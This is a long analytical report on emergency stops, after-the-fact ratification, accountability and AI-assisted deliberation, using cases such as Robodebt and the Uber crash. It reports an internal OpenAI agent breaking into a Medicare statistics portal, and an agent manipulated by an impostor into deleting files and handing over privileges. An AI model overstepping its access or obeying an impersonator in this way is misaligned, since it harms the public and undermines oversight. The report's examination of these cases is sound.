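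To get a court order stopping a system, someone has to know about the harm and be able to pay a lawyer. American courts also require the applicant to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. For a fast system, that proof may not exist until the harm has begun. If the court grants the order, the operator must obey it, which can be hard to verify if there are copies of the system elsewhere.

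The European Commission can act without a claimant. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as Perez explains, it may order a company to restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This gives a public body a powerful way to refuse a dangerous model, but only at the speed of an official investigation. Because the power also works by controlling access to the market, it is better suited to preventing harm next month than to stopping an agent that is emptying a bank account now.

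The Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but the EU has postponed this rule. Perez points out that the Act gives the button to the organisation using the system and lets no public authority press it. Operators must report serious incidents to the authorities, but they have up to 15 days to do so, or ten if somebody has died. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and only seven contained any binding requirement about stops.

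The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but not passed, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

### Wrongful stops and who controls the switch

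Making an emergency stop easy to use also makes it easier to misuse. Washington's transit authority used not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make people fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and people walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. The local transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Perez, who recounts these cases, notes that one English train company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in one year.

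Wrongly stopping an AI system can affect far more people. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way of getting round the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter to block the method. The order may have been justified, but without published evidence, people who lost the service for nearly three weeks could not judge whether it was.

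False alarms also make real ones harder to act on. Suppose a system fails dangerously once a year and its alarm goes off by mistake once a week. Then 52 of the year's 53 alarms are false, and the staff will probably learn to ignore them, as Knight Capital's staff ignored their warning emails. Raising the alarm's threshold would reduce false alarms but slow detection, so the right setting depends on how much harm a needless stop does. An agency that needlessly halts benefit suspensions pays some people for a few extra days, which does much less harm than halting the benefits themselves and leaving families without food.

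An English judge who grants a temporary injunction normally makes the applicant promise to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to have been wrong. This discourages frivolous applications, but it would also discourage a claimant with no savings from trying to stop a system that was harming her. A public fund could pay the compensation instead if she had acted in good faith.

It is hard to decide who should control the switch because the person who sees the danger often lacks the authority to act. After a refinery fire in 2012, California adopted rules for its oil refineries that let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and let the qualified operator in charge order one. AI agents may also obey impostors. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display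 name to match its owner's. A stop command therefore needs a check on who sent it, which makes stopping slower.

One reasonable arrangement would let many people start a short pause but allow only a public body to extend it. Perez would require emergency orders to give reasons, set conditions for resuming operation, and expire unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. People affected by an order could also have it reviewed promptly.

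The rule for restarting matters as much as the rule for stopping. After a halt, trading in American shares resumes by default after 15 minutes. When two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, the US aviation regulator grounded the model in March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later, after approving a repair. Passengers had no vote on either decision, but Boeing could not return the planes to service on its own judgment.

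## Approval and accountability after the fact

When nobody stops a system in time, the people it affects can only judge what it has already done. They may ratify it, which means giving approval afterwards that is meant to make the act count as authorised. Ratification suits fast systems because they can act at once and their operators can ask for approval later. Whether it makes up for missing consent depends on what people know when they approve and whether they could still say no.

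### When later approval binds

Private law has dealt with a version of this problem for centuries. Suppose an art dealer buys a painting in a collector's name without her permission. She can reject the purchase or ratify it. If she ratifies it, courts will treat the dealer as if he had her authority from the start. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, sets several conditions. Ratification generally doesn't bind her if she did not know the material facts, such as a tear in the canvas, unless she realised she was missing information and went ahead anyway. A seller who tricked or threatened her into ratifying can't rely on it. She must ratify the whole purchase or none of it. If she ratified only to avoid a loss, the dealer can't use her approval as a defence against her.

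Living with a result is also different from ratifying it. In *Forman v The Liddesdale* (1900), repairers did more work on a damaged ship than its owner had authorised. The owner took the ship back and sold it, and the repairers argued that he had thereby accepted the extra work. The Privy Council disagreed, because the ship was his and he could hardly have left it with them. Claimants who keep using a benefits system after it changes are in much the same position.

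A parliament that endorsed HMRC's Child Benefit checks after seeing only the savings estimate would be like the collector who had not seen the tear. Lazar (2022) similarly argues, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, that authorising people to exercise political power in secret is like consenting to something without knowing what it is, and that uninformed authorisation is just as doubtful as uninformed consent.

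The comparison with private law fails in one respect, because a legislature ratifies on behalf of other people. The collector will pay for the painting herself, but voters who lost nothing can approve of a system that cut off somebody else's income. A private ratification also cannot take away rights that third parties have acquired in the meantime, whereas a legislature can often backdate a law, as Parliament did when it let HMRC's computers impose penalties.

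### Emergency government

The US War Powers Resolution sets a deadline for Congress to approve military action that has already begun. Congress passed it in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after years of undeclared war in South-East Asia. A president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours, giving the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration. The law requires the president to end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days if the troops need them to leave safely. A vote to fund the troops does not count as authorisation unless Congress states in the funding law that it does.

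The Kosovo war showed how hard it is to keep to the rules of the War Powers Resolution. In April 1999, a month into NATO's bombing campaign, the House of Representatives voted against both declaring war and withdrawing, and tied 213 to 213 on authorising the air strikes. Congress then funded the campaign, which lasted 78 days, and the Clinton administration's lawyers argued that the funding amounted to authorisation. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya beyond the 60-day limit by arguing that they did not count as "hostilities". Presidents have sent Congress well over a hundred reports under the law. Only one, on the rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the provision that starts the 60-day clock, and by then the fighting was over.

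A 60-day limit gives Congress a real choice about a campaign that lasts for months, if its members are willing to make one, but not about a missile strike that ends the same night. Automated weapons could carry out thousands of separate actions before even the 48-hour report arrives.

Emergency government in the European Union has been less formal. In a passage from his book on governing by emergency, quoted by IPS Journal, the political theorist Jonathan White argues that extreme circumstances are now routinely used to justify "unconventional measures of last resort". Leaders improvise these measures across several institutions, so citizens can find it hard to tell who is in charge or when the emergency is over. On the night of 9 May 2010, for example, finance ministers agreed to set up a rescue fund for the euro, backed by up to €440 billion in guarantees. Germany's parliament approved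 its share on 21 May. Members were formally free to refuse, but refusing might have restarted the panic the fund was meant to calm.

Parliaments can regain some of this control. In September 2011 Germany's constitutional court upheld the guarantees but ruled that the government must in principle get the consent of parliament's budget committee before giving more. Prior consent was better than another vote afterwards because the committee could refuse before anyone depended on the money.

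### Voting on something already done

Voters who judge a completed act have to decide whether to reverse it, which is a different question from whether to begin it. Suppose a town discovers that its new automated traffic system will lose £3 million over its lifetime, and that removing it would cost £5 million. Residents would have refused the system if they had known this beforehand, but they would now sensibly vote to keep it, even though their values haven't changed. The same reasoning applies to any system that costs more to remove than to keep, so an operator can improve its chances of approval by making its system harder to remove.

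A later vote can still be worth having, because people know more by then. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre from January to July 2006, although most residents had opposed the idea. The city then switched the charge off, and in September its voters decided whether to bring it back. They had seen traffic fall by about a fifth, and a small majority voted yes. Because the charge had already ended, they could have rejected it without dismantling anything they relied on. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes and mostly opposed the charge, but it returned in 2007 anyway, so some people had to pay a charge they had voted against.

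Even in Stockholm, the September vote authorised only what came next. Drivers who paid the charge in March had no chance to refuse it then. Ratification can settle whether a system may continue and whether the official who started it deserves forgiveness, but it can't restore a missed chance to refuse.

### The steps of accountability

Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't depend on consent, so an official can answer even for an act that nobody approved. In practice, it requires somebody to keep a record, disclose what happened, explain it, face questions, receive a judgment and provide a remedy. Speed and scale make each of these harder in a different way.

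Software can record almost everything it does, but searching those records can be expensive. OpenAI had 50 petabytes of data under review in October 2026, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Few public agencies could afford that, so disclosure depends on the operator, which may be the only party that knows anything happened.

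Decisions are harder to explain when they come from several layers of software built by different teams. Questioning has a more basic limit, which is time. A parliamentary committee that spent one minute on each of a million decisions would need about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work, so it has to question people about the design of the system and a sample of the results.

Automated decisions are hard to judge after the fact because courts and tribunals mostly decide one case at a time. A tribunal may correct an error for one claimant while the software repeats it for thousands of others. By the time a higher court rules on the system as a whole, the operator may have replaced it and can argue that the ruling concerns an old version.

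Scale can help with remedies, since an agency that took money by computer can return it the same way. But money does little for a family that has lost its home, and people who each lost a small sum rarely find it worth suing unless they can sue together.

### Explanations owed to the public

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has defended an individual right to an explanation, which an operator would owe to the person it has harmed. Lazar argues that people who govern others owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, because they have the right to govern only with its authorisation and within limits. If citizens cannot tell who is exercising power or whether that power stays within those limits, they cannot hold anyone to account or withdraw the authorisation.

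Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, a constable orders you to pick up some litter that isn't yours. You cannot check that she is a constable, so it is hard to see why her order gives you any reason to obey. He concludes that the town tried to grant her authority but failed because it acted in secret.

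On this view, the public needs to know which rules the operator applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and which people made the important choices, but not how every part of a neural network works. The operator should also keep an audit trail that links each decision to someone with the authority to make it, and ultimately to the public. Lazar expects operators to explain decisions only when asked, but they must be able to explain any of them in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could use.

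Critics object that accuracy matters more than explanation. A patient would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a less effective one that her doctor can explain. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in controlled trials, and that patients can usually trust doctors to share their goals. Neither is generally true of governments and technology companies. Another objection is that human officials can't really explain their own decisions either. But even if an official doesn't know every cause of her own thinking, she can show which procedure she followed and what evidence she had, and an operator can do the same for software.

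Lazar is right that the public has its own claim to an explanation, but he may give too little weight to how soon an individual needs one. Citizens can wait a year for a report on how a benefits system works, but a claimant who has lost her income needs to know the reason this week, while she can still show that the agency is wrong. Explaining on request is also not enough if nobody knows there is anything to ask about.

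### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019. The welfare agency compared people's tax records with the income they had reported while on benefits, and often averaged a year's earnings over 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, her earnings averaged A$500 a fortnight. The agency could conclude that she had hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, although she had correctly reported no income for that period.

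Staff had checked about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the system was sending out about 20,000 letters a week. Claimants now had to do much of the work that staff used to do, because the agency expected them to disprove its figures, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging was not consistent with the law, but cabinet ministers approved the scheme in 2015 without knowing about this advice.

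Accountability failed even though claimants could appeal to a tribunal. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of that tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants did not know they could win on the same ground. The agency kept using the method until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

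In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. An official inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Those still working for the government faced reprimands, fines or demotion.

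These remedies were large by the standards of public administration, and most people got their money back. But the refunds came up to five years after the first debts, and some of the harm could not be undone. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after learning of debts.

### An OpenAI agent and Medicare

In June 2026 OpenAI set one of its internal AI agents to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

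OpenAI dates the breach to 18 June (19 June in Australia). It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later, and the public learned of it on 24 September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 | Nobody |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, then the agency that runs Medicare once staff read its email, and a few days later the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
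| 19 to 24 September | 5 | OpenAI and senior levels of government |

Much of the first delay was due to scale, because OpenAI had to go back through billions of runs to find the breach. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. Machine speed does not explain why OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the government. It then emailed an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and nobody dealt with the message for almost 36 hours.

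Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. When members asked why OpenAI had not told ministers immediately, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitored its agents in real time during tests and had reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age reports, which means the committee could question him largely because the company had chosen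 to send it.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). News reports presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is to "consider" it. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so the public cannot check whether the recommendations fit what went wrong.

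A separate parliamentary inquiry has since made 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The inquiry also recommended that regulators be barred from using some of the information in a compulsory report to penalise the company that submitted it, though they could still investigate independently. This would encourage companies to report quickly, but would also make it harder to punish them.

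None of these recommendations had changed the law by early December. OpenAI had disclosed the breach, explained it and answered questions, but no authority that could punish it had passed judgment. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-compiled news summary, reports that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

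### Who takes the blame

Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break into Medicare. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". People normally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns may do things its makers could not predict and its operators could not control, so neither seems to deserve blame, and blaming the machine achieves nothing. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

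One reply is that people can be to blame for a risk without foreseeing the exact harm. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite. Similarly, OpenAI could not have known that its agent would choose a Medicare portal, but it ran the agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering follows this reasoning. A company would commit it if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

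Lawmakers can also make operators pay for harm even when they were not at fault, as the law often does with dangerous activities. This compensates the victims, but John Danaher has argued that it leaves a "retribution gap", because people also want to see somebody deservedly punished. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci add that blame is only one of several kinds of responsibility that can be missing. For instance, officials may be unable to explain a decision to the public, and compensation doesn't fix that.

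The gap seems to be real only where a careful operator could not have foreseen even the general kind of harm. Robodebt was far from such a case, because its central method was simple division, lawyers had warned against it, and people could have stopped it at any time. Blame was hard to assign because so many people had each contributed a little, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

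Sometimes the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system over which she had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the operator absorbs the damage and protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

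Vasquez did neglect her job, so she was not purely a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job that required watching a machine for hours and reacting within seconds, and she was the only person a criminal court punished. A benefits official with 30 seconds for each case could easily end up in the same position, since her name would be on every approval.

### Audits and promises

An audit can reveal a fault that the operator would rather not disclose, if someone has the power to require it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. If the auditor finds fault, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.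 But the company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press describes these terms in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Signing it in public puts some pressure on the companies, and US regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers about what it does. But a court could not punish a signatory under the accord for dismissing its auditor. If the auditor found something like the Medicare breach, the accord would give Australians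 no right to hear about it.

Legal duties are of little use without enforcement either. A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires annual bias audits of certain software that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and can be fined up to $1,500 per violation. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

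## Faster deliberation and AI representatives

Audits and inquiries come after the harm because the public usually takes longer to decide than a fast system takes to act. Some researchers hope to shorten deliberation time (D) so that people can decide while they can still stop the harm. They have built or proposed tools that help people deliberate, citizen bodies that could meet at short notice, and AI systems that predict what the public would decide and act on its behalf.

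| Approach | Input | How it leads to a binding decision | Where someone can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation tools | Opinions, and votes on other people's opinions | A government, assembly or electorate adopts the result | While taking part, and in any later vote |
| Standing citizen bodies | Evidence, expert advice and discussion | Usually a parliament or regulator acts on a recommendation | Inside the body, or through parliament, a referendum or an individual opt-out |
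| AI representatives | Interviews, surveys and past votes | The agent acts at once, if the law lets it | When people grant or withdraw its mandate |

Only an AI representative could keep up with a system that acts in seconds, and it would do so by leaving people out of individual decisions.

### Tools for large discussions

Online deliberation platforms work in a loop, as Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The platform analyses the votes and shows everyone where opinion lies, and people then write more statements in response. Polis draws a map that groups people who voted alike, but a public body still has to decide what to do about it. Another platform, LiquidFeedback, also lets participants vote on a decision.

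Nobody can read everything in a large discussion. Suppose 10,000 people write 2,000 statements. A full record of everyone's opinion of every statement would have 20 million entries, but if each person votes on 50 statements, the platform has only 500,000, or 2.5%. It has to estimate the rest or do without them, so even a tool for human deliberation may involve some guessing about what people think. Grossi finds that hardly anyone has studied which algorithms these platforms should use, although the choice can affect whether a small group appears in the results at all.

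Language models can save reading time by summarising what people wrote, but Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge their record mixed. When researchers used models to summarise public comments for a US government agency, the summaries often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Models also tend to miss points that only a few people make. A summary of complaints about HMRC's travel checks might well have left out those from families in Northern Ireland, who had noticed a fault that affected almost nobody else.

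### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind went further with the Habermas Machine, which does the job of a human mediator. Its designers, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, presented it in *Science* in 2024 after experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* describes the procedure. Members of a small group each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second predicts how much each member will agree with them. The members rank the drafts and comment on the winner. The system then writes revised versions of it, which the members rank to choose a final statement.

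Tessler and colleagues compared the machine's statements with ones written by human mediators, who were fellow participants, not professionals. People chose the machine's statement 56% of the time, and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also tended to converge. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. This was good early evidence that software could draft statements that people with opposing views would accept. Language models have improved so much since then that the 56% is now mainly of historical interest.

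Palomo Hernández argues that the design puts too much value on agreement and gives people too small a role. Participants write and vote without speaking to one another. A language model generated the candidate questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The procedure gives participants no way to object to the question, and those who dislike every draft can only rank them. Organisers could let participants choose the question and argue about it face to face, but that would take up much of the time the machine saves.

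Another system, Generative Social Choice, also uses a language model to write new statements and predict who would support them. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that some such statements win support by being vague enough to hide a disagreement, and that people would read them much more critically if a real decision depended on the wording. They also ask why the losing side should accept an outcome that a language model produced by a process nobody can inspect or repeat, when the losers of an ordinary vote can at least count the ballots.

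### Making losers more willing to accept a result

The experiment that Fulay and colleagues published in April 2026 focuses on those losers. Michiel Bakker, who also worked on the Habermas Machine, co-wrote it. The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through a website that pays research participants, and tested two tools separately and together. One was a 45-minute spoken interview in which an AI asked people about their lives and their views on pay and hiring. The other was a chart that arranged the interviewees by how much a language model predicted they would support a proposal. Viewers could click on a person to hear recordings from the interview.

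About a quarter of the participants had the interview and saw the chart, a quarter had only the interview, a quarter saw only the chart, and the rest did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and the researchers fixed the results so that every participant lost every time. They also chose which people appeared on each viewer's chart so that average support matched the result they were about to announce.

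The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77, both large effects. It also raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though this estimate is less certain. The interview made people feel more heard but did little to raise their trust. Among people who had given an interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 minus an interaction effect of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If so, an agency that consults people at length and then overrules them may leave them less willing to accept the decision than if it had consulted them less.

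The participants were trusting a result based on invented percentages, although the recordings were real. In later interviews, some said they had suspected the percentages were made up, but hearing their own recording reassured one of them. The researchers had a good reason for the deception, since they needed everybody to lose, but a dishonest government could use the same chart to make a rigged decision look fair. The experiment therefore concerns perceived legitimacy. It was also small, and no participant's wages depended on the outcome.

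### Citizens on call

A citizens' assembly asks a few people to deliberate on behalf of a public too large to deliberate together. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then use a lottery to select 30 to 200 of those who accept, so that the members resemble the population (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, *From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). The members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations, which a government can usually reject. The largest assemblies meet for about 20 days. Ireland's assembly began its work on abortion in November 2016. The final decision was left to the whole electorate, and voters changed the constitution by referendum 18 months later, in May 2018.

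A standing body would save the months organisers spend finding members. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made citizens' assemblies a permanent part of city government. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has set topics for larger assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations.

These bodies meet on a schedule, and their founders did not design them for emergencies. A body that supervised a fast system would have to be more like a jury on call. Suppose 60 people had already learned how a benefits agency's software works and could meet by video within a day. If they needed another day to discuss a problem, D would be two days. They would have been too slow to stop Knight Capital's router, but they could decide whether to extend an emergency pause that somebody else had started. The public would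 have to give them that power by law, and members would need to rotate so that companies could not get to know them too well.

Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", which would give or refuse consent to uses of data on behalf of everyone affected. In one of their examples, a company wants to train an image generator on photographs that people uploaded years ago. Many of the people in the photographs never had an account, so nobody can find them all to ask. A regulator therefore convenes an assembly, which can accept the plan, accept it on conditions or reject it. If the technology changes later, a new assembly reconsiders the question. Individuals could opt out of the collective decision.

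Kyi and colleagues had not tried any of this. They call their paper theoretical, and both of its worked examples are fictional, including the one about photographs, in which the assembly refuses. They suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support, which leaves it unclear whether the company may go ahead if 60% want to refuse. If it may, a clear majority's refusal would have no effect. Companies and regulators could also depart from a recommendation if they explained why. The opt-out helps people who know that their data is involved, but a woman in the background of a stranger's holiday photograph would not know there was anything to opt out of.

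People outside an assembly never chose its members. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argued that it is wrong to expect the public to defer blindly to such a body. The members may start out thinking like everyone else, but after days of expert evidence they often don't, and they may reach conclusions the public would reject. Letting a parliament or referendum overturn the assembly's decision answers much of this objection, but it makes D longer.

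### Representatives that act at AI speed

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, imagine a powerful company whose AI obtains the permits for a construction project and displaces large numbers of people before they can respond democratically. They propose giving the public an equally fast AI representative that would negotiate limits on the project in real time and record its reasons for people to check.

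Such an agent needs a model of what its constituents care about. Edelman and colleagues think a list of preferences is inadequate because it doesn't show why someone prefers one thing to another, and the reason might be addiction or social pressure. They also think written principles such as "be helpful" are too open to interpretation. They favour "thick models of value", which record people's values in a structured form, along with how those values justify and depend on one another.

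Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If someone answers with a slogan or a Bible verse, the chatbot asks what they would consider in choosing a reply. They might say they would consider whether the girl can talk to older people she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. Software combines these judgments into a network and identifies the values that rank as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

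That study was about what a chatbot should say. An AI representative would apply the same kind of model to binding decisions, and in situations its constituents had never been asked about. People could influence it during the interviews and, if the law allowed, withdraw its mandate later, but they could not refuse consent while it was negotiating.

The method also deliberately filters out ideological slogans and preferences that are only a means to something else, which may discard some refusals. Suppose a resident tells the chatbot, "No dam in this valley." After some discussion, it records that she values her home and her community. Her representative might then accept the dam in return for new houses and a community hall, and its records could show how the bargain served her values, even though it never told the company that she had said no to the dam.

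Edelman and colleagues say that agents which merely extrapolate from people's past preferences "lack accountability", and they hope that recorded, checkable reasons will do better. But they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and they list as an open question how their own agents could keep democratic legitimacy when acting too fast for real-time human oversight. Checkable reasons would help the public question what an agent had done, but somebody would still have to face the consequences of a bad bargain.

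### A predicted approval of 70%

Suppose a heatwave is about to bring down a city's electricity grid. An AI agent can keep the hospital running by cutting off every home in the eastern district for four hours, and it has two minutes to act. It predicts that 70% of the city's adults would approve, so it cuts the power.

Even if the prediction is exactly right, the residents have not authorised the cut. If you are certain that your neighbour would lend you her car, you still have to ask before taking it, because only she can lend it. Similarly, a candidate who trailed in every poll takes office if she gets the most votes, because her right to office comes from the votes and not from estimates of them.

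The 70% figure also doesn't show who objects. The agent would predict the same 70% if the eastern district held 30% of the adults and all of them refused while everyone else approved.

In practice the prediction will be partly wrong. The model that Fulay and colleagues used matched people's stated positions 82% of the time, after 45-minute interviews on the same subjects it was predicting. If the agent were wrong about 18% of residents and predicted 70% approval, actual approval could be anywhere from 52% to 88%, depending on whether its mistakes overstated or understated support. If it predicted 60%, actual approval could be as low as 42%. The agent would probably be less accurate in an emergency that nobody had discussed with it.

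Residents could authorise the cut in advance. Suppose they had voted in the spring to let the grid operator cut off homes for up to four hours to protect the hospital, provided that the agent predicted two-thirds approval in the city and a majority in the district that would lose power. The right to cut the power would then come from the vote, and the prediction would only be a condition for using it, just as a mandate to close floodgates might depend on the height of the river. This condition would stop the agent from imposing the cut on a district that was solidly against it. But residents would also have to decide what should happen to the hospital if the condition was not met, and give the mandate an expiry date.

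A power of recall would let residents respond afterwards. The operator could ask a random sample of them whether they approved of the cut. If only 45% did, when the agent had predicted 70%, the agent would lose its power to act until residents voted to restore it. This would give residents control over the next cut, though it would not authorise the first one or replace the food that spoiled. A published record of predictions and results would show how accurate the agent was. Since an agent has no career to lose, residents should also be able to dismiss the official responsible for it.

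### Whether deliberation can be compressed

A prediction also leaves out whatever people would have learned from one another. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that deliberation is inherently slow because people need time to understand other points of view, revise their beliefs and reach an accommodation. A process that hurries them loses the changes of mind that make deliberation valuable. Enríquez and colleagues would use AI to make information easier to get, for example by translating and summarising, and leave the thinking to people.

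Lazar and Manuali make a related objection to AI representatives, which usually work from opinions that people gave in a survey. Developers could survey people again as their opinions change, but this would not give people the experience of meeting an opponent and coming to see the matter from her side, which Lazar and Manuali consider valuable in its own right. Even if software could predict what everyone would think after a week of discussion, the prediction would only be an estimate of hypothetical consent, since the losers would not have argued their case and nobody would have had to answer them.

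How much time people need is partly a question of fact. In 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, health care and other contentious subjects, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, people who saw the chart listened to recordings for about six minutes on average. They said they had learned a lot and shifted their views a little, but their measured support for the policies hardly changed. The two events were too different to compare strictly, but they suggest that a few days may be enough time for people to change their minds, while a few minutes usually isn't. Better tools and standing bodies could therefore shorten D from years or months to days, though not to the two minutes that the grid allows.

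Defenders of AI representatives can reply that elected politicians also have to guess what the public would think of a new question. They often guess badly. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American state politicians of both parties substantially overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent people poorly. They think an AI agent that worked well could follow a voter's preferences more faithfully, and that the experiment is worth running. However, they doubt that present systems are reliable enough, and they would keep language models out of formal decisions.

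The reply shows that guessing is a normal part of representing people, but a politician's authority doesn't come from guessing well. A legislator may vote on a bill because her constituents elected her, even if she misjudges what they want, and she loses that right if she loses her seat, however well she understands them. Before the vote, they can write to her or confront her at a public meeting, and she may change her mind. Voters could in principle give an AI agent a mandate and keep a means of removing it, but if it acted at machine speed, nobody would have time to talk it out of a mistake.

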